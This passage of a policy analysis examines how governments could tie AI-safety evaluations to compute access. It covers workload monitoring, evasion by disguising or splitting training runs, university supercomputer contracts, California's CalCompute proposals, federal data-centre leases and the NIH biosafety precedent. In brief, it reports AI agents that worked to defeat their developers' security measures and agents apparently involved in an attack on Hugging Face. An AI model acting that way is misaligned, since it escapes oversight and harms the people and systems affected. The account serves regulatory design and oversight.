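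A regulator could also take its own measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply wires of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

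Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of making training look like inference. They left each disguise out of the classifier's training data when testing it. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief power signature of a weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. But they added the rule to deal with that disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

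The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Renting 60,000 chips for 90 days at £2 an hour costs about £260 million. If the same slowdown applied at that scale, hiding the training run would cost an extra £100 million to £590 million. Few developers would pay that to avoid a £250,000 evaluation, but some might if they expected the evaluation to keep a valuable model off the market.

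The probe would be difficult to use widely. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, and a regulator would need physical access to the data centre and probably a continuous presence there.

### Whether the model is dangerous

Usage records do not show what a model has learned. Suppose two customers each rent 1,000 chips for a month to train models of the same size, one on legal documents and the other on virus genomes. Their bills would be identical and their power readings might be similar, but the models would pose very different risks. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not verify what data a customer had used without seeing the customer's code or data.

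The same limit applies to evaluations, which would look like ordinary inference to an operator watching power and network traffic. If the customer sent only a certificate that its model had passed, the operator would have no independent way to check it.

An evaluation condition requires a tester with access to the model. The agreement must specify how much access, because a tester who can only send questions to the finished product may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. The tester also needs the right expertise. A supercomputing centre may have nobody who can judge whether a model's advice on virology is dangerous, so it would probably have to rely on a government institute or a specialist company. The operator could then withhold compute until the tester approved the model.

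Once there is a finished model to test, the customer has little further need of the machine. A tester can examine copies saved during training, but the model may gain new abilities after that. The operator's last good chance to check the finished model is to keep its weights at the facility until the evaluation is complete.

Keeping a model's weights on the operator's machines would be hard. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes. A customer could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Operators usually meter outgoing data, so they might notice the transfer, but the customer could encrypt the file or mix it with legitimate traffic. To prevent copying, the operator would need to block large transfers in advance, which would inconvenience researchers who need to move large datasets.

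Once the weights have left the original operator's infrastructure, the customer can run the model elsewhere, train it further or publish it. The operator has no record of this and cannot stop the model by withdrawing compute. If the customer publishes the weights, nobody can recall all the copies. Serving a popular model still takes many chips, so another provider could impose its own conditions. But Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not cut off a particular model unless it could see the customer's code or data.

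### Proving a test without revealing the model

Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove that a particular model obtained a particular result on a particular test, without revealing the model's weights. Some chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents are hidden even from the owner of the machine. The chip can produce a signed statement about the program that ran there, which the customer could use as proof.

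Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One possible scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate facility that all parties trusted to run private computations.

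A signed result would still be only as reliable as the test. The result would also have to identify the exact weights tested, or a customer could submit a harmless model for evaluation and release a different one.

### Splitting the work

A customer can avoid a compute threshold by dividing a training run into smaller pieces. This is called structuring, after bank customers who split up cash deposits to avoid the reports American banks had to file on transactions above $10,000. A developer could start training a model with one provider, then move the unfinished weights to another and continue. It could also use several providers at once and combine the results periodically.

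A provider can relatively easily detect a training run split across its own data centres, because it can add up the customer's usage. If the run is split across several companies, each sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold set just above the compute used for current models makes splitting impractical, since the next generation usually needs about ten times as much. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need more than ten providers to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, but only three to train one with 2.5 × 10²⁶.

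Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. A regulator could then add up the parts of a job that a customer had split among providers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that all of them check identities and record usage. They regard the technical work as easy and agreement between countries as the main obstacle.

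They aim to delay evasion, since they do not think anyone can prevent it entirely. They consider a scheme effectively safe if it forces a developer to take at least three years to develop a model, because frontier models will be more capable by then. That reasoning works if the worry is about who has the most capable model, but less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which might be just as dangerous three years later.

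The reports would also need to identify customers consistently. A developer could set up a separate shell company for each provider, so checks on beneficial owners matter. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may limit what competing providers can tell each other. They suggest official guidance on the law and a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

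Splitting a run across distant data centres used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines training INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers could lengthen the intervals further to obscure the pattern. The largest models trained this way across continents had about 10 billion weights, and it was unclear whether the methods could keep up with frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the methods do keep up, large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

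### False declarations and cheaper training

Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare their intended use and comparing it with their actual usage. If a customer declares inference and the classifier detects training, the operator can investigate. This comparison would not expose a false statement about a model's purpose or the result of a safety test. A signed declaration is still useful if the truth comes out later, perhaps through a whistleblower, because the operator can then end the contract for dishonesty without proving that the model was dangerous.

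A harder problem is that training a model with a given ability takes less compute over time, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the number of H100s needed to train it in 90 days would fall from about 38,000 to 4,700. Many more providers could supply 4,700 chips, which would also undermine Seferis and Fist's assumption that only a few companies need to share reports.

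A government could lower the threshold, as Egan and Heim recommend if efficiency gains require it. But a lower threshold would cover more customers, most of them harmless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that governments may therefore have to monitor more and more compute over time.

### Confidentiality and surveillance

More detailed monitoring can also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, taken once a second, contain far less detail than a power recording with ten million samples a second. An operator that wants to protect its customers should therefore collect the least detailed data that its check requires, and make detailed recordings only when it has grounds for suspicion.

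Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected in 2025 that compute controls are poorly suited to domestic oversight and create a surveillance risk. His first point is persuasive for well-known domestic companies, because a government can legally require them to test their models and take them to court if they refuse, without involving their chip suppliers. Compute records are more useful for finding developers the government doesn't know about and for checking what known developers report.

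Surveillance is also a real risk. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A government that required providers to keep detailed records of AI use could later demand those records for other purposes. Monitoring built into chips would add to the risk because it could continue wherever the hardware went.

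One reply to Ball is that operators can keep records at the facility without any change to chips. They already count chip-hours for billing, and a rule could require them to report only the few customers above a high threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal would have gone much further by requiring identity checks on foreign customers of every size. A narrow scheme would avoid most of that intrusion, although a government could later widen it by lowering the threshold.

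The reply is strongest when the operator and the user are separate organisations, as they are on public computers and in most rented data centres. It is much weaker when a frontier developer runs its own data centre, because the company being checked also keeps the records. A regulator would then need tamper-resistant hardware, its own measuring equipment or inspectors on site, which would mean more of the intrusion that Ball warned about.

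## What existing public computers require of their users

The operator of a public computer can hold users to a contract and use its own records to check their conduct. The published terms for two machines in Britain and one in New York require users to identify themselves and keep to an approved purpose, but none requires anyone to evaluate a model.

### The contract for Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, the contract for using Isambard-AI, bind the user's employer. A researcher who accepts the terms confirms that they have authority to commit the university or company they work for, which is then responsible for everything that happens under its accounts. The employer may use the machine only for the research project it described in advance, and that project must have a UKRI grant unless Bristol agrees otherwise in writing.

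The university relies on a due-diligence assessment of the user or the project. The user warrants that the answers in it are true, so a false answer is a breach of contract even if the mistake was honest. The assessment also lists the places the project will send data to and receive data from, and the project may exchange data only with places that the university or UKRI has approved.

Users must also obey British and American export controls and the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets British ministers block sensitive acquisitions. Where relevant, they must comply with the EU AI Act and any British law on AI. Most of these laws would apply anyway, but because the contract also requires compliance, the university can act on a breach without waiting for a prosecution.

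One clause in Isambard-AI's contract requires users to run AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". This appears to make following guidance, which isn't normally binding, a contractual duty. If a minister published guidance that developers should have certain models evaluated, everyone training such a model on Isambard-AI might have to comply, with no change to the contract. A court might find the duty too vague to enforce unless the guidance specified the models and tests.

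The university can ask for information about a user's "Material" to check compliance. Material includes software, data and any results the user derives on the machine, so it probably covers a model trained there, and the university could ask what data went into it. It is less clear whether the university could insist on testing the model, since the clause only gives it a right to information.

The university has broad powers to intervene. If the university or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, the university can suspend access and raise the matter with the project leader. It can stop a running program, or slow or halt a data transfer, when necessary to protect its legitimate interests, the system or other users. It can also close an account for a material breach, or because the use poses a security risk to the machine or a third party. Training a model to carry out cyber-attacks might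 count as such a risk.

The rule on approved locations and the power over data transfers give the university part of what it would need to keep a finished model's weights on the machine until a tester had examined them. It would also need to recognise which transfer contained the weights.

Adding an evaluation clause would be legally simple. The university may change the terms if it considers the change reasonable and acts in good faith. It must give advance notice of material changes, and users accept them by continuing to use the machine.

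UKRI's grant to the university does not already contain such a clause, at least in the excerpt that the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing publishes with the contract. The grant requires the university to report misconduct, but defines the funded project as buying and running the machine and expressly excludes users' own research. UKRI may inspect records to verify how the university spent the money.

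### Whether companies may use it

The contract forbids "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI. Users must make their results freely available and must not do research for private or commercial gain. The grant's access principles repeat the ban.

Yet companies can apply to use the AI Research Resource, and the UK government's official page for the programme, *AI Research Resource*, lists industry among the intended users. UKRI offers small and medium-sized firms time on it to develop AI products before they go on sale. Its Gateway route covers commercial research, and its guidance sets a subsidy limit for large organisations as well as small ones.

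The University of Bristol may regard product development before launch as research. Its *Schedule 4*, which describes the purpose of the grant, defines research to include experimental development. That would explain a feasibility study, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on private gain, because a start-up developing a product hopes to sell it. Companies may instead have separate written agreements that replace the standard terms.

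Either way, the published ban does not stop companies from using the machine. If the operator is reading the ban loosely, companies may expect it to read a safety clause loosely too. If companies have separate agreements, a safety clause added to the standard terms might not apply to them, and they are the users most likely to put a model on the market.

### Two other contracts and an American network

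The University of Birmingham runs Baskerville, another national research computer, and has clearer rules for companies. Its *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* allows commercial use if the service's managers explicitly approve it and there is a suitable agreement. The policy also gives the university an express right to monitor, record and inspect how people use the machine, where this is lawful and necessary for purposes such as preventing misuse. The list of forbidden activities includes malware and cryptocurrency mining but not training a dangerous model.

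Empire AI, a computing consortium of research institutions in New York, has stricter rules on who may apply. Under the terms it adopted in July 2025, every user must live in the United States and belong to a member institution, and must show this with an institutional email address. The executive director can grant exceptions. Users cannot log in from countries on a restricted list.

Project leaders at Empire AI must also submit a short report a month after their allocation ends, and cannot get another allocation without it. An evaluation requirement enforced the same way would give researchers who expected to come back a reason to comply even after they had used all their hours, but it would not influence a company that needed the machine only once.

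| | Isambard-AI | Baskerville | Empire AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | University login or registered email, plus any due-diligence assessment | Login through an approved identity network | Institutional email and US residence, certified by the project leader |
| Purpose limit | Approved research project; published ban on commercial use | Approved activities; commercial use by agreement | Approved project |
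| Logging | University keeps records of use and can request more information | Express right to monitor, record and inspect | No monitoring clause; project report required |
| Model evaluation | None required | None required | None required |
| Sanction | Halted jobs, suspension, closed accounts, legal action | Suspension, recovery of costs, referral to funders or police | Suspension or termination without notice, possible referral to authorities |
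| Who decides | University of Bristol; UKRI's view can also trigger suspension | University of Birmingham | Empire AI; its director grants exceptions |

The National AI Research Resource in the United States is a network of many providers. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. The centre will coordinate companies, federal agencies and universities that contribute computers, data and models, and will build a single portal for users.

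A safety condition for this network would have to go either into each provider's terms or into the portal, where one clause could cover everyone. The centre's listed tasks are mainly coordination, software and user support, and do not include testing users' models. An average of $7 million a year would not pay for much testing in addition to those tasks.

### How well the contracts could support a safety condition

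The identity checks work better for universities than for companies. According to UKRI's *AIRR Portal*, a guide for applicants to the British resource, people can sign in through their university or register with an email address. A university login is fairly good evidence of identity because an employer has already checked who the person is, while an email address shows much less. For commercial cloud credits, the UK government also requires a company registration number, which leads to a public record of the firm's directors and main owners. This is close to the beneficial-owner check that Egan and Heim proposed, provided someone looks up the record and questions it.

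Some sanctions still apply after a user's hours run out, when expulsion no longer deters. Bristol can sue for its losses, including damage to its reputation, and users must cover the cost of certain claims that others bring against the university. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not party to the contract, and they might find it hard to trace it to work on a particular computer.

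Birmingham's power to refer a breach to funders may be a stronger deterrent for academics, because a researcher who depends on public grants could lose far more than computer time. A start-up that relies on private investors has less to fear from such a referral.

British operators also have a way to withhold compute until a user passes a test. Under the Innovator route for larger projects, UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they had not, it treated the first month as an assessment period and withheld the full allocation until they had shown that their work was feasible and could run at scale. The test was technical, but an operator could use the same procedure to withhold hours until a model passed a safety evaluation.

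Someone would have to do that evaluation and decide whether to stop a project. At Bristol, a university would have to judge other universities' research, which it is meant to support. UKRI can also prompt a suspension, but it funds much of that research. Neither has an obvious reason to look for dangerous models unless the government makes that part of its job.

### What the British evaluation measured

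The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage of the AI Research Resource for the British government in 2026. According to Salmon, it called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and found that capacity had met demand during the period it studied. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated that Britain's public investments in AI compute would return £6 for every £1 spent.

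The results Salmon describes do not cover compliance. To judge whether the contract worked, an evaluator would need to know how many applicants failed due diligence, how often the university checked applicants' answers, and how many jobs or accounts it stopped. Those figures would also help the government estimate the chance of detecting a breach.

The evaluation offers indirect evidence that the existing conditions are not too burdensome for the people who accepted them. The vast majority of those surveyed thought the benefits were worth the time and resources they had spent getting access. However, the survey covered people already using the resource, so it could not show how many others had been put off. None of the respondents had faced a test that might block a product.

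London Economics also noted early signs that capacity was limiting users, partly because of new allocations to start-ups. If so, the government has more bargaining power now than during the period studied.

### California's plan for a public computer

California has considered public compute and AI safety together since 2024, but it has never made one a condition of the other. The first bill, summarised in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours. It also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

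A year later he signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

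These duties apply wherever a developer gets its compute. CalCompute appears in a separate part of the law, which assigns its design to a consortium of 14 academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must recommend how to choose users and projects. It could also propose safety conditions, but the law does not require any. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The final law's section on CalCompute does not mention safety testing and calls more generally for AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable.

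That section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that a budget review in May left CalCompute out. An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities. Its director, Daniel Romo, wants CalCompute to support safety work and also give communities more say over AI.

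The consortium still plans to deliver a report by 1 January. Its recommendations may be useful, but it has no budget to build a computer, so there is nothing yet to attach conditions to.

### Supplying testers instead of developers

According to StateScoop, a November 2026 report by the Government Operations Agency recommends a different use for CalCompute, which is to give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems. CalCompute would be publicly owned and operated, and funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. The report followed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September. The order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures.

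These organisations are private testers certified by the state. A 2026 California law requires the state to certify them by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

The Next Web also gives an example of why testers might want their own resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of credits for its models that the work used, free of charge. METR also had to rely on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A company that supplies an investigator's tools can limit the investigation by limiting the supply, even if OpenAI did not do so here.

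Giving compute to testers avoids the bargaining problem, because testers want it and a developer cannot escape their scrutiny by renting chips elsewhere. In the inequality *p* × *L* ≥ *g*, better-equipped testers raise *p*, the chance that someone detects a breach. They don't raise *L*, the penalty, which has to come from the law.

Testing also needs much less compute than training, so a public computer too small to attract a frontier developer could still be useful to the people testing that developer's models. Suppose developers pay verification organisations $50 million a year and the state adds a 10 per cent surcharge. The resulting $5 million would rent 2 million chip-hours at $2.50 each, enough to run about 230 chips all year. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. With room to work, it would need perhaps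 32, so the 230 chips could run about seven copies at once. If the same chips were used for training, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at full theoretical speed, or 7 per cent of the threshold in California's law.

But chips alone do not give testers access to a model. METR's credits paid for answers from OpenAI's models on OpenAI's systems, and a public cluster could not replace those credits unless OpenAI handed over the weights. Without them, testers could still use the cluster to examine models that developers had published, run their own attacking agents or analyse records of past incidents. To test a secret model there, they would need the developer's consent or a legal right of access. They would also need very good security, since a public computer holding several companies' unreleased models would attract thieves.

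The surcharge would raise money only when developers paid for verification, so if verification stayed voluntary, CalCompute's budget would shrink when developers lost interest in outside checks.

Britain already uses a public computer partly in this way. Isambard-AI's grant covers AI safety research, and its access principles list the government's Frontier Model Taskforce among the public bodies the machine should serve. That taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The grant gives the institute compute but does not require any company to supply a model for testing.

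### The direct mandates in the same report

The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals of the state's November report, which would not rely on public compute to make developers cooperate. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

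A developer could not avoid these duties by turning down public compute or building its own data centre. A testing mandate could also give certified testers a right to examine unreleased models, which CalCompute does not provide. Public compute would then help testers examine those models without depending on the developer for machines.

A mandate still needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. If delaying a new model costs a developer £10 million a day, the $1 million maximum fine in the 2025 law equals the cost of about two hours' delay. A developer might rationally risk several such fines to release a model on time. An order to shut down a model would be a far greater threat, because the developer would lose the model's income while the order lasted.

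California would also have to enforce the rules against companies whose data centres are in other states or abroad. It has more influence over AI companies than most governments because, according to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. But the 2025 law doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and neither would a new state mandate.

The proposals are still recommendations. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature would have to pass the mandates and separately fund CalCompute.

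## Conditions attached to public land and public money

A frontier developer has little use for a public computer, but it may want land with a large power supply. In January 2025 President Biden tried to trade such land for safety commitments through Executive Order 14141, but President Trump revoked the order before the Energy Department had invited any proposals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has attached safety rules to its grants since 1976, so we have much more evidence of how well those rules work.

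### What Executive Order 14141 offered

The order, published in the Federal Register, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites, if possible. The sites were for "frontier" data centres, defined as those that could produce a model roughly matching or beating the best of its day. Tenants were to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

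Tenants would have received no subsidy. They had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of construction, environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They also had to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. The advantage of a federal site (*b*) would therefore have come mainly from speed, because agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. A developer that could build just as quickly on private land would have gained almost nothing. If each day's delay in opening cost a developer $10 million, a site that opened three months sooner would be worth about $900 million, far more than the cost of an evaluation.

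### The duties in the lease

The two departments were to write these duties into their leases, as far as their legal powers allowed.

| Duty | What the tenant had to do | Who would have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow cyber, physical and supply-chain standards, including for model weights | Defense or Energy, using standards chosen by the Commerce Department |
| Evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Defense or Energy, as landlord; the institute would take part in the evaluations |
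| Government access | Join regular national-security assessments and offer models to the government at market rates or better | Defense or Energy, within procurement law |
| Investment | Report who financed the site and the models run there, and limit the role of investors judged a security risk | Defense or Energy, which would judge the risk |
| Spare capacity | Plan to offer compute not needed for frontier training to start-ups and small firms on equal terms | Defense or Energy, though the duty covered only the plan |

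The security requirements had the strongest enforcement. The Defense Department was to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its sites, if the law allowed.

The evaluation duty was broad but vague. It applied to models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a company could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. But the tenant only had to sign an agreement to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The order set no deadline for testing and no standard for passing, and gave nobody the power to delay a release. The departments could have added such terms to the leases, but they did not have to.

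The duty might also not have applied to the company that built the model. The order let one company own a data centre and another operate it, and required the owner or operator to sign the agreement with the institute, so an AI developer that only rented chips there might not have signed anything. The owner could not have handed over the developer's model for testing unless its contract with the developer allowed it.

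The agreement would have changed little for some developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release, so their *c* for another such agreement would have been close to zero. Under a lease, however, a landlord could also have acted if they stopped cooperating.

That landlord's main threat would have been to end the lease. This would have been an enormous loss for a company with billions of dollars of equipment on the site, but the government would also have lost a data centre it wanted for national security. A tenant might reasonably doubt that a department would end a lease over a late evaluation. Smaller penalties, such as daily fines, would have been more believable. Outsiders could not have forced the department to act, because the order gave them no rights to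 enforce in court.

### How the evaluation duty disappeared

The Energy Department stopped pursuing some of these duties while the order was still in force. In April 2025, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* asked companies about 16 possible sites. The department kept the order's target of opening data centres by the end of 2027 but cited a new Trump order on removing barriers to AI. The possible lease terms concerned costs, liabilities and electricity rules. The department asked whether tenants could share computing resources with researchers but proposed no model evaluations.

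President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its evaluation duty, on 23 July 2025, through a single sentence in a new order, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

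Trump's order offered companies more while requiring less of them. It directed agencies to make federal land available for large data centres and to speed up permits for them. It also told the Commerce Department to launch a financial support programme, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Any of these could have carried a safety condition, but the order did not require companies to test their models.

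The Energy Department picked four sites the next day, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. They were Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. The department said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that it could choose partners by the end of the year.

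McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that the Department of Energy offered no funding at Idaho National Laboratory and wanted rent mainly in cash. Applicants could volunteer computing resources or other contributions. The department expected tenants to spend 6 to 18 months on development and one or two years on construction, then operate for at least ten years.

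### What survived at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) gives much more detail about the lease terms at Oak Ridge, which kept some of the security and investment duties. Tenants had to be American companies under majority American ownership and control, disclose foreign connections, and report changes within 15 business days. The department could keep reviewing foreign influence throughout the term and end the lease if a tenant could not reduce a serious risk. The tenant could not appeal that decision.

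Applicants also had to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department would refine it with the winner and could demand changes later. But the security plan was only one part of the "project plan", which was among the least important factors in choosing a winner. The most important were the return to the government and the applicant's finances.

Neither the general lease requirements nor the list of possible mandatory clauses included model evaluations, government access to models or spare capacity for small firms. A future administration might try to use the other clauses for AI safety. The department may enter the property at reasonable times, and it must approve any sublease. It can also require extra protection when it finds a security risk, and the theft of model weights could plausibly count as one. But using a site security clause to regulate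 what a model can do would risk a legal dispute, and a right to enter the building would not give an inspector access to an encrypted model.

### What happened to the sites

Leasing has gone more slowly than either administration planned. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) announced lease talks for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River, with about two gigawatts of power generation on the site. One gigawatt is close to the power draw of the largest AI data centres in 2026, so the government can offer sites at frontier scale. The agency had not yet awarded a final lease, and its announcement did not mention model testing. Amentum is an engineering contractor and does not train frontier models, so its lease would have to pass any evaluation duty on to the AI company using the chips.

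Later that month, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) described a project in western Kentucky that the department expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reported that the project would include a gas complex. According to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, the department decided not to accept the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

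The delays suggest that federal land offers less of a head start than the 2025 deadlines implied. They also leave time to add an evaluation clause at Savannah River, which is much easier to do during negotiations than after a tenant has signed.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

The Trump administration returned to model testing in 2026 without using land as leverage. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to models before release. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

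These arrangements cover the biggest developers wherever their data centres are, while Biden's leases would have covered only models connected to a few federal sites. But the leases would have been easier to enforce, because a tenant that broke its promise could have lost the site, whereas a company that abandons a voluntary commitment risks its reputation and its relationship with the government. The audits may reveal little about a model's abilities if the auditors only check whether a company follows its own procedures.

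### How the recombinant DNA rules work

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with it because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules the following year, and the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines, now called the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, also cover some projects that the NIH does not fund. If an institution receives any NIH support for this kind of research, it must apply the guidelines to all such research that it conducts or sponsors, including work funded by a company or charity. A researcher therefore cannot avoid the rules by moving a risky experiment to a private grant at the same university.

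Each institution must set up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to it. A researcher describes a planned experiment, and the committee assesses the risk and checks that the laboratory has suitable containment. Containment ranges from level 1 for the safest work to level 4 for the most dangerous. Some experiments also need NIH approval, while many routine ones are exempt. The institution must report significant problems and violations to the NIH, usually within 30 days.

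If an institution breaks the rules, the NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research there. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval before starting any new work of this kind.

An equivalent condition for AI would require a company that leased one federal site to evaluate all its frontier models, including those it trained and ran on private land. Biden's order did not require this. Such a condition would stop a tenant from moving its riskiest work off the site, but it would raise *c*, so fewer frontier developers would want the lease.

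### How well institutions complied

Violating the guidelines carries a large potential penalty. Suppose a university would save $100,000 by skipping a biosafety review but could lose $200 million in grants. Even a one-in-2,000 chance of losing the grants would satisfy *p* × *L* ≥ *g* and be enough to deter it. But *p* depends on both the chance that someone notices and the chance that the NIH acts. The researcher who decides to skip the review may also give little thought to the rest of the university's grants.

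Institutions have sometimes complied badly. The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested meeting minutes from hundreds of biosafety committees. The group's *Mandate for Failure* (2004) reported that some committees rarely or never met and that others would not release usable records. A committee that never meets cannot be reviewing experiments properly. However, the group was a critic of the system, and poor minutes do not prove that experiments were unsafe.

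Gene therapy trials, which the guidelines also covered, provide stronger evidence. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial in 1999. The NIH then requested records of serious adverse events from researchers who had used the same type of virus to deliver genes. They disclosed 691 events, but had reported only 39 of them as promptly as the guidelines required. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the therapy did not necessarily cause these events, but the failure to report them left the NIH without information it needed to judge the risk.

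As far as the public record shows, the NIH has rarely used its power to withdraw money, though it does not appear to publish a count. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of DNA in their insulin research before the NIH had certified it as safe. They destroyed the material and kept their funding. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval from his university.

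The NIH may withdraw few grants because cutting a university's funding would punish many researchers who had done nothing wrong and stop medical work that the NIH wanted. The Energy Department would face a similar problem if it had to close a data centre to punish its tenant. A less likely explanation is that the threat works so well that the NIH seldom needs to use it, which is hard to accept for gene therapy because of the reporting failures.

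Other laws have provided more usable penalties. The Food and Drug Administration halted the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials in 2000. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who lie to obtain federal money. The government could use the same law to enforce a safety condition by requiring developers to certify their compliance each time they receive a payment.

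A stricter law, passed in 2002, regulates work with certain dangerous microbes and toxins, whoever pays for it. In 2007 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, used public-records requests to reveal that Texas A&M University had not reported a laboratory worker's infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium covered by the law. Federal officials suspended all the university's research on the regulated microbes and toxins, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The regulator could stop the dangerous work without cutting off grants for everything else. But it still learned of the infection through a campaign group, so a strong penalty did not solve the problem of detection.

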